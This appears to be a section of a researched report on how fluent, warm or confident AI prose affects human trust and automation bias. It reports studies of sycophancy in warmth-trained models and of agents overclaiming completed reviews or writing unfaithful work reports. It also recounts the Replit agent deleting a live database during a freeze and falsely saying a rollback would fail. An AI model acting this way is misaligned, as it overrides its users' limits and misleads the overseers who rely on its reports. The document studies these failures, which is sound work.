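*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) found that words can keep people from losing trust in an automated aid after they see it make errors. In three studies, students at Cameron University used an aid to help them decide whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. They considered the aid trustworthy at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had received an explanation of why the aid might err. Students who received the explanation trusted and relied on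 the aid more, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

So language can increase people's reliance on a machine without improving the machine. But the effect came from the explanation's content, and nobody varied the quality of the writing. A student who knows why an aid fails may reasonably expect errors only in certain cases, and a clumsy explanation might have reassured her just as well. The finding is most relevant to agents that explain their own mistakes. If Nadia's agent told her that it had overlooked the date change on overnight flights, she might trust it again sooner than she should, particularly if it had not corrected the fault.

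### What a study of fluency has to show

People overrely on automation even when it gives them only gauges, alerts or bare categories. To attribute overreliance to fluency, a study must therefore show that people overrely more on a system that writes well than on the same system without the prose. Comparing operators who get a polished report with operators who get a curt note is not enough, because a curt note is also language. The study also needs groups that receive no prose, and the agents in every group must make the same errors.

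| Comparison | What a difference would measure |
|---|---|
| No agent against an agent with bare output, such as a flight number and an "approve" button | Reliance on the agent without prose |
| Bare output against the same facts in plain sentences | The effect of putting the output into language |
| Plain sentences against polished ones, equally confident | The effect of fluency |
| Hedged sentences against assured ones, equally polished | The effect of expressed confidence |

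Suppose that operators who book their own flights choose a wrong ticket on 5% of difficult trips. Operators who see only an agent's bare output accept 50% of its wrong tickets on these trips, and those who read a polished report accept 60%. A study that compared only the first and last groups would find a 55-point increase and might attribute all of it to the writing, although the writing accounts for only ten points.

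The researchers would also need to know how often operators accept correct tickets. If that rate rises from 80% with bare output to 90% with a polished report, the gap in acceptance between correct and incorrect tickets is still 30 points, and the prose has made operators more willing to accept any ticket. If the rate stays at 80%, the gap shrinks to 20 points, and the prose has made operators worse at telling correct tickets from incorrect ones.

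Another way to isolate the machine's influence is to record a person's judgment before she sees its output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes a measure that counts only cases in which someone first judged correctly and then followed wrong advice. This excludes mistakes people would have made anyway. The measure works less well for Nadia, who delegated the search to avoid doing it herself, than for a pathologist, who can examine the slide first.

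People also defer to other people, so studies of automation bias need to compare advice from a machine with the same advice from a person. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The label made no difference to their accuracy. Some of what is called automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to defer to advice.

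*Source-Dependent Deference* tests AI agents in the position of the human. It gives them false findings, either through a software tool or in prose attributed to a source, and measures how often they abandon a correct answer. The two methods had different effects, but the paper acknowledges that its design cannot show whether the source caused the difference. Research on human operators could easily have the same problem, because prose usually differs from an alert in length, detail and apparent author at once. The paper also found that the agents' reasoning traces did not disclose when they had changed their answers. An operator may therefore rely on an agent that has relied on a faulty tool, without any sign of this in the trace.

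### Evidence from language models

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the fluency and persuasiveness of language models raise the risk of automation bias to a new level. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this as plausible but reports that none of the studies it identified tested it directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that automation bias persists with newer AI tools and that its size appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

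*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is the best-known recent experiment. Forty-four physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. One group was offered error-free advice, while the other was offered advice with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases. About 70% consulted the advice. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the physicians whose advice contained errors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others.

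The trial can't show how vulnerable physicians are to a "fluency trap", the question NEJM Clinician raises in its summary. Both groups had access to fluent advice, so the difference between them measures the harm of wrong advice compared with correct advice. There was no group with a bare diagnosis, which would have shown what the prose added, and no group without advice, which would have shown how much the errors worsened physicians' usual performance. The trial also can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it.

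Language-model output may also be harder to check than a gauge, which could increase overreliance regardless of how fluent the output is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to verify. A paragraph of diagnostic reasoning takes longer to verify than a gauge reading. To isolate the effect of fluency, a test would have to use polished and plain versions that are equally easy to check.

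The effect can be hard to find outside the laboratory. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial with real patients, examined whether physicians were copying the assessments of a chatbot called PreA into their clinical notes. A classifier was barely better than chance at telling whether a note came from a physician who had PreA's help, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly between the two groups. The paper calls this compelling evidence that physicians were not simply adopting PreA's assessments, but it is weaker than that, because the comparison can't detect physicians who copied an assessment they would have written anyway. The trial also planted no errors, so it can't show what physicians would have done with a wrong assessment.

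Wen and colleagues' experiments on approval training come closer to isolating the effect of the writing, because they compared the same model before and after its arguments became more coherent. But more coherent arguments differ from less coherent ones in content as well as style, and no readers saw the model's answer without an argument.

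## Treating a machine as a person

Unlike a gauge, an agent that reports in prose can seem like a person. Nadia's agent writes "I've checked the arrival time against your meeting", as a colleague might, and it also expresses doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure"). She may then judge its report partly as she would a colleague's. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) defines *anthropomorphism* as the tendency to attribute humanlike characteristics, motivations, intentions or emotions to the behaviour of nonhuman things.

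An operator who treats an agent as a person may see it as more competent (better able to do the task), warmer (friendly and well disposed towards her), or having more *agency* (a will of its own and the freedom to act otherwise). Some psychologists use "agency" for the capacity to reason and plan, which counts here as competence. The argument about fluent agents concerns competence. If a friendly report wins trust because it seems well meant, the argument is wrong about why trust rises. Operators might also trust an agent less if it seems to have a will of its own.

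### Social responses to computers

In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum presented ELIZA, the first conversational program, as a mock psychotherapist, although it only applied simple rules to the words users typed. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2025), in *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models*, argue that such role-playing encourages unwarranted trust. Someone who accepts a program as a therapist also credits it with a therapist's abilities, whether or not it has them. Similarly, Nadia might assume that a program that talks like a travel agent knows that an evening flight from Boston lands the next day.

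Epley and his coauthors proposed three factors that determine when people anthropomorphize: how readily their knowledge of human beings comes to mind and seems to fit, how much they want to understand what the thing is doing, and how much they want company. Nadia is at work and probably not lonely, but the first two factors apply to her. She knows far more about people than about language models, and the agent writes as people do. *The Embodied Hijack* (2026) cites a systematic review which found that users attribute beliefs and intentions even to systems they acknowledge have none, most robustly when the system produces language and responds to what they say.

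People can also treat a computer socially without believing anything about its mind. Nass and Moon (2000) reviewed experiments in which people applied social rules to ordinary computers. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) summarize one line of this work, in which people rated a computer tutor more favourably in its presence than elsewhere, as if to be polite. In Fogg and Nass's *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (1997), users gave more help to a computer that had helped them earlier than to a different one, and they worked longer and better for it. Nass and Moon also describe an experiment in which people thought a "specialist" television set had better content than a "generalist" one.

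Nass and Moon argued that people follow social habits mindlessly, and concluded that anthropomorphism could not explain these results. Participants in the politeness experiments firmly denied having been polite to a machine. An operator who insists that her agent is only software may therefore still treat it as a colleague, so asking her what she believes would not show whether she does.

### Intelligence, feeling and advice

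*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) distinguished the intelligence people attribute to a chatbot from the feelings they attribute to it. In the study, 410 American adults answered 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. These choices actually came from people who had done the task earlier, and were right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants' first answers.

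Participants also rated ChatGPT's capacity for ten mental states related to intelligence, such as planning and reasoning, and ten related to feeling, such as fear and happiness. On a scale from 1 to 100, the ratings averaged 59 for intelligence and 12 for feeling. When the advice contradicted their answer, participants switched 58% of the time. Those who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence switched more often, while those who credited it with more feeling switched somewhat less often.

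Participants who thought ChatGPT more likely to be conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they took no more of its advice (a correlation of −0.10).

The result fits the idea that perceived competence leads to reliance, but it provides little evidence about where the perception comes from. Colombatto and colleagues measured these attributions without changing them, so some other trait may explain why certain people both rated ChatGPT as intelligent and followed its advice. Because the advice was only the name of a country, participants' opinions of ChatGPT must have come from earlier experience or from the introduction to the study, which mentioned ChatGPT's articulate responses.

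*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) varied the warmth, competence and empathy of chatbots in more than 2,000 conversations with 115 people. Warmth and competence both predicted trust, but only warmth predicted how human the chatbot seemed. People can therefore trust a capable chatbot more without finding it more human, and fluency could increase trust without anthropomorphism. The effects were stronger for personal subjects, such as relationship advice, than for objective ones, which presumably include flight times.

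### Friendly chatbots that give wrong answers

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) tested whether a conversational style makes people believe false health advice. Their 477 participants thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each submitted one prompt from a prepared set and received a reply containing misinformation, written in either a highly conversational or a much less conversational style. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

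Participants found a chatbot's false advice more credible when its style was highly conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the *negative machine heuristic*, the assumption that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgements or detect emotions. The conversational style made participants less likely to apply this assumption. The chatbot therefore gained trust by seeming less like a machine, not necessarily by seeming better informed.

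The experiment also compared four approaches to verification. One group saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, a second had to press a button to check it before continuing, a third could press such a button if they wished, and a fourth had no verification tool. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that nearly half of the participants checked when they had the option. Trust fell only among those who pressed a button.

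People who chose to check may already have been more sceptical, which would exaggerate the benefit of the optional button. The compulsory button is better evidence because participants did not choose whether to press it. But everyone received false advice. A conversational style might have made true advice more credible too, and checking may have made people more suspicious of everything.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions and a chatbot whose initial answers were right on three and wrong on three. Participants could question the chatbot further, search the web or consult other AI tools. In half of the conditions, the chatbot rewrote its neutral answers in a warm style, starting with "Amazing question!" and including emotional words and emojis. The facts stayed the same, so the experiment came close to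 changing only the prose, although it varied friendliness rather than fluency.

When the chatbot was wrong, participants agreed with the warm version more often than the neutral one. Under the statistical model, someone with an even chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of accepting it from the warm one. Yazan and colleagues emphasize this result because the corresponding effect for right answers was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). But the two effects were almost the same size, since the same calculation gives 66% for right answers. The simplest reading is that warmth made people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. The data give no good reason to think it made them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

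Participants with the warm chatbot also did not get significantly fewer questions right when it was wrong. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

Warmth also had no detectable effect on checking. In the experiment by Sah and colleagues, a confident adviser discouraged people from paying to find out how he had done, but in this study checking depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted ordinary websites for every question and 63 for none. Those who trusted chatbots more in general were less likely to check. Those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot tended to reject its answer, whether it was right or wrong.

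### Warmth and accuracy in the models themselves

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that making a model warmer can make it less accurate. They rewrote replies from real chatbot conversations to be warmer while trying to keep the content the same. Then they trained five models, ranging from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

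The original models got 4% to 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the probability of a wrong answer by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The gap between warm and original models was 11.9 points when the user said they were sad, and 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs is called *sycophancy*.

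Most of the models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, which suggests that training had not simply damaged them. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models gave shorter replies than the originals, but adjusting for length reduced their average increase in errors only to 7.0 points.

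A developer can also make a model warmer without retraining, by instructing it to be friendly. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports that such instructions caused similar but smaller and less consistent losses in reliability in two models. When the question contained a false belief, error rates rose by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in the other.

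These results make warmth a sign of lower accuracy. Suppose an original model gets 20% of its answers wrong and its warm version 27.4%, and a reader is equally likely to be talking to either. The likelihood ratio of a warm reply, for correct answers against wrong ones, is then about 0.82. Because this is below 1, a reader should trust a friendly reply slightly less than she otherwise would, but Yazan's participants were more willing to agree with one.

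The tests used models from 2024 and measured their answers rather than their performance on tasks, so the size of the effect in current agents is uncertain. But operators do state beliefs in their instructions. If Nadia had written "I think the Thursday evening flight gets me there in time", an agent inclined to agree with her would have been more likely to buy the wrong ticket, and she would have been less likely to notice the mistake.

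### Trust after an error

An operator who treats an agent as a person may also forgive its mistakes as she would a person's. Dietvorst and colleagues had found that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. In three experiments by De Visser and colleagues (2016), participants received advice from a computer, a humanlike avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust fell less when the adviser was more humanlike, an effect the researchers call *trust resilience*. The effect was stronger when uncertainty was greater.

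When the advisers also made humanlike attempts to repair trust, the differences between them largely disappeared. A language-model agent can easily apologize, and the apology may restore trust that the agent's work does not justify, as explanations did in the studies by Dzindolet and colleagues. Trust that survives an error is harmless when the error was a fluke, but in these experiments the adviser was getting worse, and people should have trusted it less.

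*Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* describes a later replication, in which 60 people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with recommendations from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The recommendations started out entirely correct and ended up entirely wrong. Trust declined differently across the advisers, but there was little evidence of resilience in any of them. This weakens the original finding but does not overturn it, because the replication used a vocabulary task and a small sample. It is therefore still unclear whether a humanlike manner protects an agent's reputation.

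### Handing over the wheel

Everything above concerns advice or answers, which a person can still reject. Granting autonomy means letting a machine act. In the best-known experiment on this, *The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014), 100 people used a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car. A second had a car that could control its own steering and speed, while an experimenter explained its features and suggested when to use them. The third had the same car with a name (Iris), a female gender and a recorded human voice, which read essentially the same script as the experimenter.

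After a drive of about six minutes, participants answered questions about the car. They then drove a second course, where another vehicle pulled out and hit them. The researchers had designed the accident to be practically unavoidable and clearly the other driver's fault. They recorded each participant's heart rate and had 42 students rate from videos how startled the participants looked, on the theory that someone who trusts a car stays calmer in it.

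| Measure | Ordinary car | Self-driving car | Self-driving car with name and voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike mind (0 to 10) | 2.63 | 5.86 | 7.30 |
| Stated trust (standardized) | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Calmness in the accident (standardized) | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 |
| Share of time looking away | 0.1% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

On a combined measure of trust, drivers with Iris scored about half a standard deviation higher than drivers of the nameless self-driving car. When the measures were taken separately, the two groups showed a statistically significant difference in calmness during the accident, but not in their answers to the eight questions about trust, which included one on how willing they were to give up control to the car.

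Calmness is a doubtful measure of trust. People were no calmer in the nameless self-driving car than in a car they drove themselves, though they said they trusted the self-driving car considerably more. A pleasant voice might also soothe people without changing their opinion of the car's driving.

The measure of humanlike mind has a different problem. Participants rated the car's intelligence and its ability to sense its surroundings, foresee events and plan a route, all of which a buyer would want from any self-driving car. Waytz and colleagues report that seeing a humanlike mind in the car statistically accounted for the rise in trust, but this may largely mean that people trusted a car they thought competent. The finding is still useful for the argument about fluent agents, because it suggests that a name and a voice can make the same machine seem more capable. However, it leaves open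 whether seeing the car as a person contributed to the rise in trust.

The experiment does not quite measure how much autonomy participants granted the car. Participants could switch on the self-driving features with buttons on the steering wheel, but the researchers do not compare how long each group left them on. The closest measure of supervision is the time spent looking away, which was almost the same in both self-driving groups and so low that a difference would have been hard to detect. The researchers also did not vary how well the car drove, so the experiment cannot show whether the extra trust in Iris was excessive.

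Other attempts to raise trust by making a machine look human have failed. In *Simple manipulations of anthropomorphism fail to induce perceptions of humanness*, Cockram, Bartlett and McCarley report that their changes neither made an automated aid seem human nor improved trust in it. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* compared an aid pictured as a humanoid robot with one pictured as a camera eye. Under the paper's theory, a humanlike picture may make an aid seem more trustworthy but won't help people judge when to use it, because a picture carries no information about reliability. These results apply less clearly to language, which appears to be a stronger sign of a mind than a picture is and can carry information about reliability if a designer includes it.

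### Fear of betrayal

Humanlike features might even reduce trust. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* sets out a theory that an AI system appears more capable when it seems to think and choose for itself, which increases trust. But people especially dislike being let down by someone who could have chosen otherwise, which is known as *betrayal aversion*. The more a system seems to have a will of its own, the worse people expect to feel if it fails them, and this may outweigh the gain in trust. The article's examples of features that could backfire are a name, a gender and a voice, all of which Waytz and colleagues gave to Iris.

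The theory also holds that people mostly consider whether a system's designer is trustworthy when the system seems to have little agency, but whether the system itself is trustworthy when it seems to have a lot. Nadia might blame the company that made a booking form for its faults, but blame a talkative agent itself for a wrong ticket.

Waytz and colleagues found that drivers blamed the self-driving car 0.44 standard deviations less for the accident when it was called Iris. The other driver caused the crash, so this result only appears to contradict the theory. A fair test would need a crash that the named car caused, such as steering into a parked car.

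In *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo provide experimental evidence that betrayal aversion affects people's decisions to hand over money. They used a trust game, in which one player entrusts money to another, who can either repay the trust or exploit it. The second player was either a human or a machine programmed to repay or exploit trust with the same probabilities as humans. People trusted the human less, even after the researchers accounted for their beliefs about how others would behave and their attitudes to uncertain odds.

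Entrusting money is more like granting autonomy than accepting a quiz answer is. But the machine in this game only copied human choices, and the theory is about machines that seem to choose for themselves. If an agent's prose makes it seem more like the human player than the machine, Nadia could think it more capable but be less willing to give it her card.

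## Confident wording and actual accuracy

Nadia's agent wrote that everything was in order for her trip. If it had written "I think this flight gets you there in time, but please check the date", she would probably have opened the ticket. Having agents admit doubt can therefore reduce misplaced trust, but only if they express doubt more often about their mistakes than about their good work, and if operators respond to it.

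### Measuring confidence against results

A language model writes by computing a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can treat the highest probability the model gives to any option as its *internal confidence* in its answer. Readers normally see only the model's expressed confidence. Both kinds of confidence can differ from the model's accuracy, the share of its answers that are right.

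*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. It groups claims by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups:

ECE = sum over groups of (claims in group ÷ all claims) × |average confidence − share right|

The *Brier score* works claim by claim. It compares each stated probability with the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong:

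Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

Lower is better on both measures. A separate measure, the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is used for discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

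Suppose an agent makes ten bookings and gets six right. It might state its confidence in any of these ways:

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% for five (four right) and 40% for five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

If the agent always states 90%, all ten bookings fall into one group, where confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.30. Each right booking adds 0.01 to the Brier total and each wrong one adds 0.81, for a total of 3.30, or 0.33 per booking. If the agent always states 60%, it is perfectly calibrated, but Nadia cannot use its figures to find the four bad tickets. If it states 80% for five bookings and 40% for the other five, three of the four bad tickets are in the 40% group, so she knows which tickets to open first.

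### How well agents predict their own success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested coding agents on 100 software repairs from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, where the average repair changes 107 lines in about four files. After one agent attempted a repair, a second agent running on the same model inspected the result and estimated the probability that it was correct.

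| Model | Repairs that succeeded | Average estimate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

Every model's average estimate was more than double its success rate. The AUROCs were close to chance, so an operator would have had little reason to prefer a repair the agent rated 90% likely to succeed over one it rated 70% likely.

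Reading the finished work may have made the models worse at judging whether a repair would work. All three models' estimates had higher AUROCs before the repairs were attempted (0.62, 0.53 and 0.64) than after the models read the results, though the differences are not statistically significant. In one task, which was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the model first estimated a 45% chance of success because the repair depended on knowing the exact name of a setting. After reading a plausible patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that surface plausibility swayed the model, much as fluent agents are argued to sway human readers.

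Claude's doubts during a repair were no better a guide to the outcome. Its average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell slightly further on repairs that succeeded than on those that failed.

Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs, instead of asking it whether the repair was correct, reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. But GPT's estimates fell about equally for good and bad repairs, so they became no more informative. Rescaling GPT's original estimates with a standard statistical method reduced ECE to 0.01, but rescaling keeps the estimates in the same order, so it cannot help anyone tell good repairs from bad ones.

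In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked ten models to estimate their chance of success again after every step of a repair, expecting the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with the task. Only four of the ten were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than at the start, and every Claude Sonnet model grew more overconfident. Claude's estimates fell in the study by Kaddour's group, perhaps because that group questioned an observer, while Barkan and colleagues questioned the model doing the work. The two studies also used different Claude models.

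Overconfidence also affects which tasks an agent accepts. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming contracts in a row, each paying a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure. They chose the tasks so that a model had an even chance of being able to do each one. Every model kept predicting that it would succeed more than half the time, even with its earlier failures in context. Given those estimates, its decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational. Some models, notably the Claude Sonnet ones, learned to decline more contracts and earned more. Overconfidence would presumably also lead an agent that decides for itself when to ask for approval to ask too seldom.

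These figures probably overstate the problem for everyday tasks. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. The repairs in Kaddour's test were hard for the models of early 2026. A newer model that completed 70% of them and still estimated a 75% success rate would be nearly calibrated, though it might be no better at spotting its failures.

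### Reports of work that was not done

An agent's report of what it has already done should be easier to get right than a forecast, because the agent has a record of its own actions to consult, while a forecast can be wrong through bad luck.

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. He had imposed a freeze that should have prevented any change. Fortune (2025), drawing on Lemkin's posts, reported that the agent then told him a rollback would not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. Lemkin also accused the agent of fabricating reports and user data (SFist, 2025).

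The details come mainly from Lemkin, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The agent's access to live data, rather than its wording, made the deletion possible, and Masad responded by separating development databases from live ones. The wording mattered afterwards, because if Lemkin had believed the agent's false claim that a rollback would not work, he might have given up data he could still recover. That claim was pessimistic, and the agent also apologised for "a catastrophic failure on my part". An operator could easily take such frankness as a sign that the rest of the account was reliable.

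In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured false reports in newer agents. They gave twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, sets of files to review, such as the code of a payments service before its release. The prompt asked each agent to say how it had scoped its review. They counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it had reached the model. By this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%).

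In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything. It did not disclose the gap in another 27.5%, and admitted it in only 19.6%. The agent falsely claimed a complete review in 409 runs and could have truthfully claimed one in at most 366, so more than half of these claims were false.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had covered every file. Agents that admitted gaps missed even more (76.8%), but they had warned their readers. Within the Claude and GPT families, stronger models were no less likely than weaker ones to falsely claim a complete review.

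Smyth and colleagues designed the reviews to be demanding, and found that simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. Their rates therefore apply to long, tedious jobs, which are the ones people most want to delegate.

Agents make false claims in ordinary work as well. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim contradicted the agent's own records or went beyond what they supported. This figure counts reports with such claims, not failed tasks. In one case, the agent created four files as asked but reported that the total had risen from six to fourteen, when it had risen to ten.

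Yang's group also analysed 339 claims from cases where a developer had challenged an agent's report and the agent had conceded the point. About 69% of the claims overstated what the work had achieved, though the agent had often made real progress. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the developer's request was still unfulfilled. Fixing such problems took a median of three further turns from the developer and under six minutes of the agent's time. That is a modest effort, but the sample includes only problems that somebody noticed.

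Comparing a report with the record catches many of these errors. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that checks each claim for the kinds of discrepancy they had found, and it caught 87% of the unfaithful claims. The same model caught 60% when they gave it the same records and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

Agents' admissions of failure seem more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build and improve other agents, nine final reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure did. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an operator with limited time should check claims of success first.

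### How wording changes readers' confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated how likely it was that a model's answers to exam and trivia questions were correct. They saw the model's wording but not its internal confidence. Most had no special knowledge of the exam subjects, so they had to judge largely by the text.

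The models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. The models computed useful information about their own accuracy, but most of it did not reach the reader. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated how often the models were right.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer, and varied the length of the explanation. Readers were more confident in an answer when the model's wording was more confident. They also trusted an answer more when it came with a short explanation than with none, and more still when the explanation was long. Longer explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.54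 for long explanations and 0.57 for none.

This is good evidence that text can raise trust in an answer without making the answer better. It is weaker evidence about fluency, because a longer explanation also gives more reasons. Readers who cannot assess those reasons may still think it sensible to trust an answer more when it has more of them.

The researchers then estimated what would happen if a model's wording always matched its internal confidence, by keeping only the judgements where the two matched. Participants' calibration and discrimination both improved, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not, because recognising a doubtful answer did not give them a better one. When participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. Nadia is in a better position than the participants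 because she can open the ticket.

The way an answer expresses confidence can greatly affect how many people rely on it. Zhou and colleagues found that 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% on "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% on "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% on "I am certain it's". A developer could easily choose between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" without thinking about it, even though reliance on the two differed by 16 percentage points.

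*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on hedging in which 404 people answered yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI answers. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that were plain, sometimes began with a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but…"), or sometimes began with an impersonal one ("It's not clear, but…"). The first-person hedges made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it, and people answered more questions correctly. The impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. The difference could be due to chance, so the experiment does not establish that the two kinds of hedge work differently.

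Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. People nevertheless became more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. The hedges may have prompted them to check the sources that the system linked to.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, others saw a score for each step of its reasoning, and others saw shading on individual words to show uncertainty. The shading made people agree with the model more often. Scores for each step made them less likely to check outside sources, and no version reliably improved accuracy. People may take detailed expressions of uncertainty as a sign of careful work.

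### When there is an answer to hand

Some of the apparent effect of confident wording may come from receiving any answer at all. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some received advice from a language model that got these questions wrong almost every time.

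In one experiment, people without the model declined to answer 44% of the questions, and people with it declined 3%. The gap was smaller in the other experiments but always large. Across the experiments that measured accuracy, when no money was at stake, people without the model got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2% right. Since people with the model attempted more questions and still got fewer right, some of them must have abandoned answers they would have got right alone. In one experiment, people also rated their confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 without the model and 75.9 with it. When money was at stake, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5.

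To see whether consequences would make people more careful, the researchers paid some participants ten cents for each right answer and took away ten cents for each wrong one. Declining cost nothing. These are the results from an experiment that repeated the payment rule with every question:

| Condition | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No model, no payment | 32% | 28% |
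| No model, payment | 41% | 27% |
| Model, no payment | 2% | 11% |
| Model, payment | 8% | 16% |

Payment made people consult the model less often (4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3), decline more often and get more answers right, but their results were still not close to those of people without the model. These averages imply a loss of about six cents a question with the model and about half a cent without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to the model would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but payment increased declining by a similar amount in both groups. The results were similar when they displayed the advice automatically instead of on request.

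The experiments test the effect of showing people an answer, but they don't test the effect of its tone, because nobody received the same wrong answer in hesitant or clumsy prose, or as a single word. Marcoccia and colleagues think fluency may contribute, but they say they cannot separate its effect from that of trust in AI or the ease of committing to an answer that is already there.

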